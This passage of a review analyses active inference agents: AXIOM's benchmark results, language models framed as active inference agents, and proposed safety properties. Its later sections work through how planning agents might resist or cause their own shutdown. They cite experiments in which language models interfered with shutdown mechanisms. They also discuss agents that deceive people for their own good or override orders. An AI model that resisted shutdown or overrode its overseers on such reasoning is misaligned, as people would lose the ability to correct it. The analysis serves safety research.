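Removing information gain raised AXIOM's average score in eight of the ten games. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but the gains in Cross and Drive are not. Heins and colleagues explain that seeking information can lead the agent into situations that are informative but lose it points. Removing the merging step hurt performance more in some games, cutting the score from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. AXIOM's success therefore seems to depend more on its assumptions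 about objects and its method of simplifying what it has learned than on seeking information.

Those assumptions also suit the games unusually well, since the same team designed both. BBF and DreamerV3 had to learn from pixels that objects exist. Heins and colleagues confirmed that more than 10,000 steps improved the two models' performance in the games where they had done no better than chance. The team also acknowledges building AXIOM's assumptions by hand, and leaves more complex games, such as Atari and Minecraft, to future work.

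| | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 0.3–1.6 | 6.47 | 420 |
| Updating the model (milliseconds per step) | 18 | 135 | 221 |
| Planning (milliseconds per step) | 252–534 | None | 823 |

AXIOM is much smaller than BBF and DreamerV3 and updates its model faster than either. But with planning included, it takes 270 to 552 milliseconds per step, which is slower than BBF (135) but faster than DreamerV3 (1,044).

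AXIOM's model is also easy to inspect and correct directly. Researchers can plot where on the screen it predicts rewards and penalties. When they changed the colours of the objects halfway through a game, AXIOM treated them as new types, and its score dipped while it relearned how they moved. Restricting it to identifying objects by shape alone restored its performance.

### Who has checked the results

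VERSES, which developed AXIOM, advertises a normalised score of 0.77 for it against 0.48 for DreamerV3, and says that AXIOM became competent in 3,175 steps, compared with 24,207 for DreamerV3. VERSES also submitted the paper, its proofs and the source code to Soothsayer Analytics, a data science consultancy, for review.

In *Verses' AXIOM*, Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal (2025) describe the result as an independent validation, although Agrawal was a research assistant at VERSES. They ran AXIOM and DreamerV3 ten times on each game but did not rerun BBF. Their AXIOM scores were close to the original ones. DreamerV3 did better than AXIOM in Cross, Drive and Impact, where it scored 204 to AXIOM's 188. AXIOM took 304 to 857 milliseconds per step and DreamerV3 took 975 to 1,414.

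This is good evidence that the published code produces roughly the published scores, but it is not evidence that AXIOM would do as well in games someone else designed. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) describes its test as "simplified Atari-style games", which fairly summarises how far the result extends.

### Choosing which experiment to do

AXIOM seeks information about how objects behave. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* extends this to seeking information about which rule governs a task. Friston and colleagues took inspiration largely from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover.

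Suppose an agent sees three coloured balls and must name a colour. It knows that the correct answer is always the colour of the ball in one fixed position (left, middle or right), and considers these three rules equally likely. If all the balls are red, answering "red" will be correct under every rule, so the agent learns nothing. If only the left ball is red, answering "red" will be correct under one rule and wrong under two, and the expected information gain is 0.64 nats. An agent that can choose its puzzles should therefore choose ones with mixed colours. Including this gain in expected free energy makes the agent prefer actions that separate the remaining hypotheses.

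The agent also needs a quick way to compare rules. Friston and colleagues use Bayesian model reduction, which calculates the evidence for each simpler model from what the agent has already learned under a more general one, so the agent does not have to relearn the task for each rule. They demonstrate the method in a simulated three-ball task in which the agent must look at a ball to see its colour. They call this a partial solution to the ARC-AGI-3 challenge because the agent already knows how the game works and lacks only the rule for a correct answer.

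Friston and colleagues also claim that "one cannot learn to be curious". They reason that the value of an observation depends on what the agent currently believes, so no fixed function from observations to actions can capture that value. Their reasoning holds for a function that takes only the latest observation. But an agent's beliefs depend on its initial assumptions and its history, so a network that receives the whole history could in principle learn when to look for information. Language models take a long history as input, so the argument does not show that they cannot learn to explore.

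### Comparison with large neural systems

Active inference agents have done best where data are scarce and the designer knows roughly what kind of world the agent will face. They represent their uncertainty explicitly, which helps them choose informative actions and helps people inspect them. The evidence that they use little power is weaker. AXIOM has few parameters, but its developers measured its running time, not its energy use, and de Vries's argument about limited power has not yet been tested.

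None of these results compares with what large neural systems can do in 2026. De Vries himself says that systems based on language models rival or exceed experts at tasks such as processing documents and writing code. By contrast, *JAXbounce*, published in October 2026, presents a Pong-like game as a step beyond low-dimensional environments for active inference. Its evaluations cover more than 10,000 simulated agents, but it leaves amortised inference and better ways of sampling plans to future work.

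Agents can also gain the advantages of an explicit world model without active inference. *Tycho* (2026) uses 25 ARC-AGI-3 games to test agents whose world models are computer programs. The best version completed 166 levels in 10,354 actions, which was nine more levels and 20% fewer actions than a version that reasoned directly. To show that expected free energy adds something, researchers would have to give two agents the same world model and let only one of them use the full score. An AXIOM experiment that removed information gain from the score came close to this test, and the simpler score did better in most games.

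### Language models as atypical active inference agents

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. Training lowers the average surprisal of each token given the ones before it. The model computes these probabilities directly, so it doesn't need an upper bound on surprisal such as variational free energy.

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) compare this training with perception. The training text corresponds to sensory input, and the model improves until it predicts that text well. Because text reflects the world, they expect a model with enough capacity to learn about the world as well as language, and they cite evidence that language models do.

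Kulveit and colleagues also use the comparison to explain why language models present false information as fact. Suppose a listener hears only snatches of conversation from different years, places and speakers. If someone says that a woman drew her sword and shouted "Heretics must die!", the listener might be hearing history, a fantasy story or a person playing a video game, and would have to treat imaginary worlds as seriously as the real one. They therefore suggest training models on documents in a more systematic order, with a more stable context. The suggestion is testable, although one could also reach it without active inference.

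Active inference agents also act, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that language models do too. They treat a model's outputs as the active states of a Markov blanket. The outputs affect the world when people publish them, carry out plans the model suggests, feed them into other software or pick up ideas from them. Some of these effects appear in text on the internet, and so in the training data of later models.

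On this account, language models mostly lacked a fast path from their outputs back to their inputs. An animal that moves its hand sees the result at once, but in 2023 developers trained a new generation of models only about once a year, and most effects of the old model never reached the new one. Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to narrow this gap by training models on earlier models' published text, then on conversations with users, and eventually by updating them continuously. They predicted that models would then become more aware of themselves and learn to change the world to match their predictions.

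The last prediction does not follow from a closed loop alone. Suppose that 20% of hotel reviews would use the word "charming" without language models, but a model predicts 60%. If the model writes half of next year's reviews, the overall share will be 40%. If a successor trained on those reviews predicts 40% and writes half of the following year's reviews, the share will be 30%. The prediction error falls from 20 percentage points to 10, partly because the first model's reviews moved the overall share towards its prediction. But its training rewarded it only for matching existing text, not for having that effect. A model could learn to make the world more predictable only if its training took into account how its outputs later affected its prediction error.

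### Tools, memory and training on results

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) write in *Active Inference* that the main trend in commercial AI is agents that carry out workflows. These agents get results back in several ways.

| Arrangement | How results return | What they change |
|---|---|---|
| Training on web text | Some effects of the model's outputs appear in later text | A later model's parameters |
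| Tools | The result of a command appears in the model's input | The model's next outputs in the same task |
| Saved memory | The model reads notes from an earlier session | Its outputs in later sessions |
| Reinforcement learning | A training program scores the model's attempts | The parameters, in favour of outputs that scored well |

A language model that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message closes a loop between action and observation in seconds. It can test a hypothesis by acting, as the woman watching a hand on a screen did when she moved her fingers. Its parameters stay the same, but the error message changes what it predicts and does next. This resembles inference in the standard agent, which can also update its beliefs without changing its model. Kulveit and colleagues counted web search and learning from context as minimal versions of the loop, and reserved the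 full version for cases where a model's actions during deployment affect later training.

Reinforcement learning supplies what the hotel reviews lacked, because it credits outputs with their results. A common method maximises the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model, p₀. Reversing the sign and dividing by the penalty's strength, β, gives a quantity to minimise:

KL( q ‖ p₀ ) − (the average under q of r / β)

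Here q is the new distribution over outputs and r is the reward. The expression has the form of variational free energy, complexity minus accuracy, with reward in place of accuracy. The best q is proportional to p₀ × exp(r/β). For example, say the original model gives a good answer with probability 10%, and the reward is 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones. Then β = 0.5 raises the probability of a good answer to 45%, and β = 0.2 raises it to 94%.

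One can therefore describe such a model as inferring which outputs would earn reward, much as a planning agent infers which actions would lead to what it prefers. But the formula has no term for information gain, so the model will learn to look things up only if doing so helps it earn reward, as with the reward maximiser that checked the cue before choosing an arm. It will likewise learn to make the world match its predictions only if reward depends on that. The loop matters, as active inference holds, but what a model learns from it depends on what its developers reward.

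### Must a world model come from acting?

In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) see a deeper difference between language models and animals. They define a world model as a set of hidden states and a model of how actions change them. Animals acquire such models by moving around, handling objects and regulating their bodies, and people then attach language to what they already know. Most current AI systems learn in the reverse order, starting with text that people selected and adding other kinds of data, including any experience of acting, later and usually in much smaller amounts.

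If someone asks a robot to pass a cup and be careful because it is fragile, the robot needs to know where the cup is, whether it is within reach, how to grip it and how the speaker would feel if it broke. Pezzulo and colleagues doubt that text alone can supply all of this knowledge.

Evidence from neuroscience supports the view that abstract thought in animals builds on systems for movement. Researchers recorded 109 neurons in a *C. elegans* worm that could not move, and found patterns of activity corresponding to seven states of movement, such as going forwards and turning. The worm's nervous system seems to contain a ready-made model of its own movements. In mammals, the brain cells that map physical space have patterns of activity before the animal has any experience of navigation, and action then aligns these patterns with the world. Rats use some of the same cells to keep track of the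 pitch of a sound, and people seem to use a similar code to compare others' competence and popularity.

However, evidence about how animals acquire world models does not rule out other ways of acquiring them. The theorem of Richens and colleagues, described earlier, shows that an agent's competence can imply that it has a world model, however it was trained. Kulveit and colleagues, replying to an earlier version of the argument, add that a language model interacts with the physical world even though it has no tangible body.

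A stronger reason to think that action matters is that causes and signs can look the same in passive data. Someone who only watched a barometer and the weather could not tell whether a falling needle causes storms, but could find out by moving the needle. Text partly solves this problem because people have written down what happened when they intervened, so a language model can learn that barometers do not cause storms. It is less likely to learn how hard to grip a particular wet cup, because nobody has written that down.

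This would explain why language models do well with documents and code, where their tools return results from the environment they work in. De Vries reckons that a football team of human toddlers would probably beat the current champion humanoid robots. That fits Pezzulo and colleagues' view that physical skills require experience of acting. It does not show that robots need active inference, because the gap may also reflect expensive hardware and scarce data.

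### A proposed measure of agency

Wilson and colleagues want to measure how much agency an AI system has, whether or not its designers used active inference. They require that an agent act on beliefs and desires, that its actions follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and that an observer can trace each action to its causes. An active inference agent meets these requirements by design because its beliefs, preferences and scores are explicit. But Wilson and colleagues also say that its rationality is "guaranteed given the agent's generative model", and attribute odd behaviour to odd beliefs or preferences. Since every active inference agent meets the rationality requirement, it cannot be used to rank these agents by how much agency they have.

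For a number, they use empowerment, an existing measure of how much control an agent has over what it will observe next:

Empowerment = the maximum over p(a) of I(A; O)

Here A is the agent's action, O is its next observation, and I is their mutual information, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. If the agent has three actions and each leads to a different observation, empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. If every action leads to the same observation, empowerment is 0.

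They calculated empowerment for one simulated agent, whose beliefs they set by hand, in a maze like the junction described earlier. One arm holds cheese and the other gives an electric shock. The agent can go left, go right or visit the cue.

| Situation | What the agent expects its actions to lead to | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Left and right each offer an even chance of cheese or shock; the cue shows an arrow | 1 bit |
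| After entering an arm | Every action leads to the same observation again | 0 bits |
| After seeing the cue | One arm gives cheese, the other a shock, and the cue shows the same arrow | 1.585 bits |

At the start, the agent cannot tell what going left or right will lead to, so it has only two distinguishable options. Seeing the cue gives it three. This supports Wilson and colleagues' hypothesis that gaining information increases control, at least in this maze. They call the three values low, intermediate and high agency, and suggest that each suits a different form of governance. But the three values describe the same agent in different situations. A person locked in a room also has less empowerment than she had outside, though she is no less of an agent in the ordinary sense.

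The measure also leaves out how the agent chooses, so it gives the same score to a skilled agent and to one that acts at random if both have the same beliefs about what their actions do. Wilson and colleagues consider a stricter version that counts only the actions the agent would take, but an agent that loves cheese would then always score 0, because it always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese.

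Wilson and colleagues report that the result depends on how a modeller describes the observations. In the standard version of the maze in pymdp, a software package for active inference, the agent also observes its position, which makes 24 possible observations. Each action then leads to a different observation, so empowerment is at its maximum from the start and the cue can't increase it. They propose counting only the kinds of observation the agent has preferences about. This solves the problem in the maze, but only if the observer already knows what the agent prefers.

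Whether an action provides information also depends on the hidden states in the model. In Wilson and colleagues' model, entering an arm provides no information, because the same hidden state represents being in an arm whether the arm holds cheese or a shock. The animal at the junction did gain information by entering an arm, because its model included the position of the food.

They have not applied empowerment to a deployed AI system, where these choices would be much harder. Suppose a language model can write any of 50,000 tokens, and each one appears in its input at the next step. If a token counts as an action and the next input as an observation, the model's empowerment is log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits, even if it writes nonsense. If the only observation is whether it has completed a task, its empowerment is at most 1 bit. Researchers could still compare two systems fairly by using the same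 actions, observations and time span for both and measuring the actions' real effects. The comparison would show which system had more control over those particular outcomes, which is narrower than showing how much agency it has.

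## What the theory says about the goals and safety of artificial agents

Baltieri (2023), in *The free energy principle and the internal model principle*, says that an active inference agent's goals can probably differ from those its designer assigned.

### Do all agents seek the same means?

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as money, electricity or staying switched on. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that rational agents adopt such subgoals because they make future success more likely. Leventov, who defended the free energy principle against Byrnes, equates instrumental convergence with minimising expected free energy. His argument has three steps:

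1. An active inference agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, but the theory does not say how far ahead it should plan. The natural horizon is its whole life, which for a machine might have no end.
2. Over an endless future the total is infinite. The agent can still improve its position by learning to plan accurately further ahead and to carry out its plans better.
3. These improvements help with almost any preferences, so agents with different preferences will all pursue them.

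The second step needs to be corrected. If one plan adds 1 nat to its total at every time step forever and another adds 2, both totals are infinite and neither is lower. Comparing the average per time step would rank the plans correctly, and so would giving less weight to later time steps. Reinforcement learning researchers use both methods.

The third step does not depend on free energy. Suppose a delivery robot has one attempt at a delivery, with a 50% chance of success if it sets out at once and a 90% chance if it recharges first. A robot that looks only one step ahead sees no benefit in recharging, but a reward maximiser that looks two steps ahead will recharge, whatever it is carrying. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead" and makes the same point about staying switched on, which helps an agent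 under a wide range of reward functions.

Minimising expected free energy can even weaken convergence. If the robot's preference prior gives 0.6 to a successful delivery and 0.4 to a failed one, setting out at once, with a 50% chance of success, scores 0.02 nats, and recharging first, with a 90% chance, scores 0.23. The robot chooses the lower score and ignores the charger, because 50% is closer than 90% to the preferred 60%. If the prior gives 0.99 to success, the scores are 1.61 and 0.14, and the robot recharges. Convergence therefore comes from long-range planning combined with strong preferences, and an active inference agent with mild preferences may show less of it than a reward maximiser.

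In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, Wen (2025) predicts that groups of active inference agents will develop convergent strategies such as budgeting their computation, forming coalitions and protecting their own stability. These predictions are for future experiments to test. Competition for limited resources could also produce the same strategies in other kinds of agent.

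### Does a self-evidencing agent preserve itself?

In *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI*, Leventov argues that a self-evidencing agent already pursues the "ultimate" goal of preserving itself. In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022), Friston, Ramstead and colleagues similarly say that an intelligent system should seek observations consistent with "its own continued existence".

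An agent could preserve its body, its model or its preferences. A greenhouse robot preserves its body by staying out of the rain, its model by stopping anyone from erasing or retraining it, and its preference for 21 degrees by making sure something keeps the greenhouse at that temperature. In an animal, the three usually survive or perish together. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) discusses "mortal computation", in which software cannot outlast its hardware. Ordinary software can, so an engineer can copy the robot's model into a new body and scrap the old one. The robot could also satisfy its preference by installing a better controller and switching itself off.

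Self-evidencing alone does not make an agent try to stay on. The agent does so only if its model gives a high probability to staying on. Suppose a device's model gives a 99% probability to being off after midnight. Being on then has a surprisal of 4.61 nats and being off has one of 0.01, so the device gathers evidence for its model by switching off.

Whether a planning agent accepts being switched off depends on its preference prior. Suppose a robot can either allow a shutdown or block it and keep working. If it blocks the shutdown, it has an 80% chance of finishing its task. It can always tell which outcome has occurred, so there is no ambiguity. The table gives the expected free energy of each choice in nats.

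| Preference for finished / unfinished / off | Allow shutdown | Keep working | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.18 | Keep working |
| 0.505 / 0.028 / 0.467 | 0.76 | 0.76 | Neither |
| 0.10 / 0.10 / 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.80 | Allow shutdown |
| One third each | 1.10 | 0.60 | Keep working |

The second robot is indifferent to shutdown only when its chance of success is 80%. At 95%, continuing scores 0.63 and the robot would rather block the shutdown. At 50%, continuing scores 1.44 and the robot would rather be off, so it might press the button itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites Elliott Thornley's requirement that an agent neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button, but drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because an agent should perhaps encourage one if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. The second robot, however,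 would encourage one merely because its task was going badly.

The last robot has no preferences between the three outcomes, yet it still favours staying on. Staying on would let it find out whether it finished the task, which is worth 0.50 nats of information, while being off would teach it nothing. Over ten such tasks the difference grows to 5 nats, which makes staying on about 149 times as probable as shutting down. Information-seeking can therefore bring back a drive to stay on, even in an agent that has no preference for doing so.

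A designer could remove this drive by always scoring shutdown the same as the agent's best alternative. The agent would then have no reason to block the button or press it, but it would also have no reason to repair a broken button. Repairing safety measures is part of corrigibility, the broader goal that Nate Soares and colleagues set for agents in 2015.

The designer also has to decide how to score the time after a shutdown, because active inference does not determine which calculation is right. If the first robot in the table counts "off" as its outcome at every later step, the penalty is 30 nats for ten steps off and 1.8 for ten tasks, so the robot resists shutdown. If the calculation ends at shutdown, the total penalty for switching off is 3.0 nats. The robot would still work through ten tasks, but the penalty for twenty is 3.7 nats, so with twenty ahead it would switch itself off at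 once.

A designer can also give an agent a preference for survival by accident. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) compares four ways of specifying preferences for agents in a 3 × 3 grid. Leaving out "goal shaping", which adds preferences for intermediate steps, changed which plan the agents inferred they were following. If a designer makes staying charged one of these steps, the agent will value staying charged even when that no longer helps it reach its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a case in which people want an agent to shut down. If the agent gets credit for each step towards shutting down, it may stay on to keep collecting the credit.

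In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, cited in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. In the paper's own tests, a small model chooses between the words KEEP and STOP, and the paper stresses that choosing KEEP does not show a motive to survive. *Existential Indifference* (2026) suggests that resistance to shutdown most likely comes from training text full of human self-preservation, in which case developers could change it with further training. The interference also fits the ordinary argument that an agent must keep running to finish its task. Neither explanation requires the model to be self-evidencing.

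### Does curiosity make an agent cautious?

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) argues that minimising expected free energy makes an agent cautious. The risk term steers the agent away from outcomes that its preference prior makes improbable. The ambiguity term leads it to explore first when a situation is unfamiliar, for example by asking a user what a request means.

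Suppose a gardening robot has a bottle that contains fertiliser with 80% probability and weedkiller with 20%. Its preference prior assigns a probability of 0.6 to fed plants, just under 0.4 to unfed plants and 0.0001 to dead ones. The robot plans one step ahead.

| Action | Preference cost | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour the bottle on the plants | 2.25 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
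| Do nothing | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Read the label | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Test the bottle on a neighbour's plant | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Curiosity helps here, because without the information term the robot would have no reason to prefer reading the label to doing nothing. Once it has read the label, it can feed the plants safely. But a reward maximiser that looked two steps ahead would also read the label, just as it would check the cue at the junction.

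The danger in the last row is that the robot's preferences cover only its own garden, so a test with a 20% chance of killing the neighbour's plant scores the same as reading the label. If the designer adds the same aversion to dead plants next door, the test scores 1.84 nats worse and the robot will favour the label. In this case, the added preference prevents harm that curiosity could have caused.

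An agent can sometimes do harm just by learning something. Suppose a care robot can open a man's letters and reseal them without his noticing. Opening them would change nothing the robot has preferences about, so the information term favours doing it. The robot can probably guess less about the contents of a more private letter, so it expects to learn more by reading it. To prevent this, the designer has to treat "the robot has read the letter" as an outcome in its own right and make it improbable under the preference prior.

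The risk term does not guarantee caution either, because an agent with moderate preferences may gamble even when it could be certain of getting its best outcome.

Researchers have also derived caution from an agent's uncertainty about its objective, without needing expected free energy. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed in 2017, a robot can act or let a person decide whether to stop it. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 1 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Acting is then worth 0.2 on average, while waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 if she would stop only a bad plan. A robot that was certain its plan was good would gain nothing by waiting. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends this game to cases with incomplete information and proves that a small set of safety values makes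 an agent corrigible in a single round, with no incentive to shut itself down.

### Shared beliefs and shared goals

Friston, Ramstead and colleagues propose a network in which people and machines share parts of their world models. In their example, six people exploring a dark room soon discover an elephant by telling one another what they feel. The network would be one large factor graph, and each agent would be a section of it. Agents would pass messages about the parts they share and attend to the messages they expect to learn most from. Because each message includes a measure of its uncertainty, people could inspect the beliefs behind a decision.

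The paper is a research plan. Its roadmap lists shared intelligence as "established" in theory, but lists a working demonstration as "aspirational", with a timeframe of eight years. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that technical means alone cannot solve problems of bias and power.

The main gap is in the claim that "shared goals emerge from shared narratives", meaning shared generative models. Suppose two identical robots are nearly out of power and there is only enough electricity to charge one. Their models agree on every fact. Each has a preference prior of 0.9 for "I am charged" and 0.1 for "I am flat", so each assigns 0.11 nats of surprise to being charged and 2.30 to being flat. They compete because "I" refers to a different robot in each model. Exchanging more messages would only make each more certain that the other wants the electricity.

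If both robots instead preferred that the one closer to an injured person be charged, they would have the same goal. Agents can also share a goal without sharing beliefs, as when two doctors disagree about a treatment but both want the patient to recover.

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, tested the difference between predicting others and caring about them. Their agents played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. An agent scores each action by:

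G = (1 − λ) G_self + λ G_other

G_self and G_other are the negatives of the two players' expected payoffs, and λ is the weight the agent gives to its partner. If the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability *p*, then in a single round cooperating scores better than defecting when λ is greater than (1 + p)/5. An agent with a λ of 0 should therefore always defect. The required weight rises from 0.2 when the agent is certain its partner will defect to 0.4 when it is certain its partner will cooperate, because the agent gains more by defecting against a cooperator.

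In the simulations over many rounds, too, learning to predict their partners did not make selfish agents cooperate. When both agents gave enough weight to each other, they cooperated steadily, but when only one did, the other exploited it. Planning further ahead greatly increased cooperation with a partner that copied the agent's last move, and slightly reduced it when the agent expected little reciprocity.

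This is the best evidence for any of the proposals discussed here, but it does little to support active inference in particular. Albarracin and colleagues set the weight λ by hand and calculated the payoffs from the game's table, not from the agents' preference priors. A reinforcement learning agent could use the same weight.

### Agents that learn what others want

Da Costa and colleagues propose an agent that infers another's world model from what the other senses and does. They define a person's well-being as the log probability that her model gives to her experience, and harm as its negative, or surprisal. They express Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, that a robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm, by giving the agent a preference prior that makes greater harm exponentially less probable. The agent then acts to keep harm low and to find out how the person is doing.

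On this account, the agent could learn Asimov's second and third laws from the first. Disobeying people surprises them, so the agent would learn to obey. It can prevent harm only while it exists, so it might also learn to protect itself, which is another example of instrumental convergence.

Da Costa and colleagues present this as a mathematical sketch. They say the laws are far from practical beyond toy examples, and agents that can represent others with different models have yet to be developed. They also recognise that a competitive agent could use its understanding of people to manipulate them, and that a benevolent one might deceive people for their own good. The benevolent agent would also override explicit orders if it judged that people would be better off, so they recommend limiting its powers until it understands human interests better than people do. Such an agent could also refuse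 a shutdown order if it judged that staying on would be better for people.

The definition of harm is a more basic problem. Someone with chronic pain may expect to be in pain on 90% of days. A day of pain then has a surprisal of 0.11 nats and a day without pain has 2.30, so by this definition relief would harm her. The agent could avoid this mistake by measuring harm against her preferences instead of her forecasts. But Da Costa and colleagues rely on "expectations are preferences" to read her preferences from her model. If the two are separate, the agent cannot infer what she wants from what she expects alone.

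People may not have one consistent set of preferences to infer, either. *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* combines predictive processing with the view that a mind contains several agents, and argues that such a mind would cause problems for some methods of learning human values. The addict described earlier might want the drug, want to stop wanting it and expect to relapse. An agent that learned only from his behaviour could not tell which of these to serve.

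In the theoretical paper *Dream of Being* (2022), Adam Safron, Zahra Sheikhbahaee and colleagues propose that artificial agents acquire values through social and emotional learning, somewhat as children do. One simple mechanism would be for an agent to update its preference prior by counting the outcomes people approve of. If it starts with one count each for sharing and keeping, and people then approve of sharing 18 times, its preference for sharing rises from 0.5 to 0.95. If it instead counts what people do, and they share on 9 of 18 occasions, the preference stays at 0.5. The agent therefore has to distinguish what people approve of from what they do. Even then, it would learn the values of whoever raised it, good or bad.

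### Preferences written in sentences

Wen proposes storing an agent's beliefs, preferences and constraints as sentences people can read. A language model would use them to predict the results of plans and rank the plans by expected free energy. Agents would work in a hierarchy, with human values at the top, instructions passing down and reports of errors passing up. Wen has not built the system, but he suggests testing it on abstract reasoning puzzles and measuring whether the agents accept correction and keep to their original constraints.

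The central difficulty is that readable sentences may not determine what the system does. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, clearly but wrongly described how it had added two numbers. Wen worries that Constitutional AI, which trains language models on written principles, may similarly teach them to produce safe-sounding text without acting on it. He also lists the assumption that language makes a system transparent as an open problem in his own proposal.

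He also wants the language model to interpret two equivalent formulas for expected free energy and continue until the results agree. This could catch mistakes in reasoning, but both formulas would give the same wrong answer if the agent started from a false belief.

Minimising surprise does not necessarily make an agent accept correction, although Wen claims it does. If an agent does not expect correction, being corrected is surprising. The agent could reduce that surprise by changing its model or by avoiding the people who correct it.

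### What is specific to active inference

Most of these ideas apply to any agent that plans with a model. Such an agent can seek power as a means to its goals, resist or accept shutdown, infer what people want, and give weight to what happens to others. Its designers can also write its goals in plain language, and most of the proposed safeguards add or change preferences in this way.

Three ideas depend more closely on active inference. The first is the match between predicted and preferred outcomes, which can make an agent with mild preferences stop seeking further resources. Safety researchers could test this by comparing active inference agents with reward maximisers as the agents' preferences grow stronger. The second is the built-in value of information, which helped the gardening robot but also gave an agent without preferences a reason to stay switched on. Engineers can choose whether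 to add a similar bonus to other agents, but in active inference it is part of the standard score. The third is the definition of harm as surprisal, which is the least promising because people can expect to suffer.
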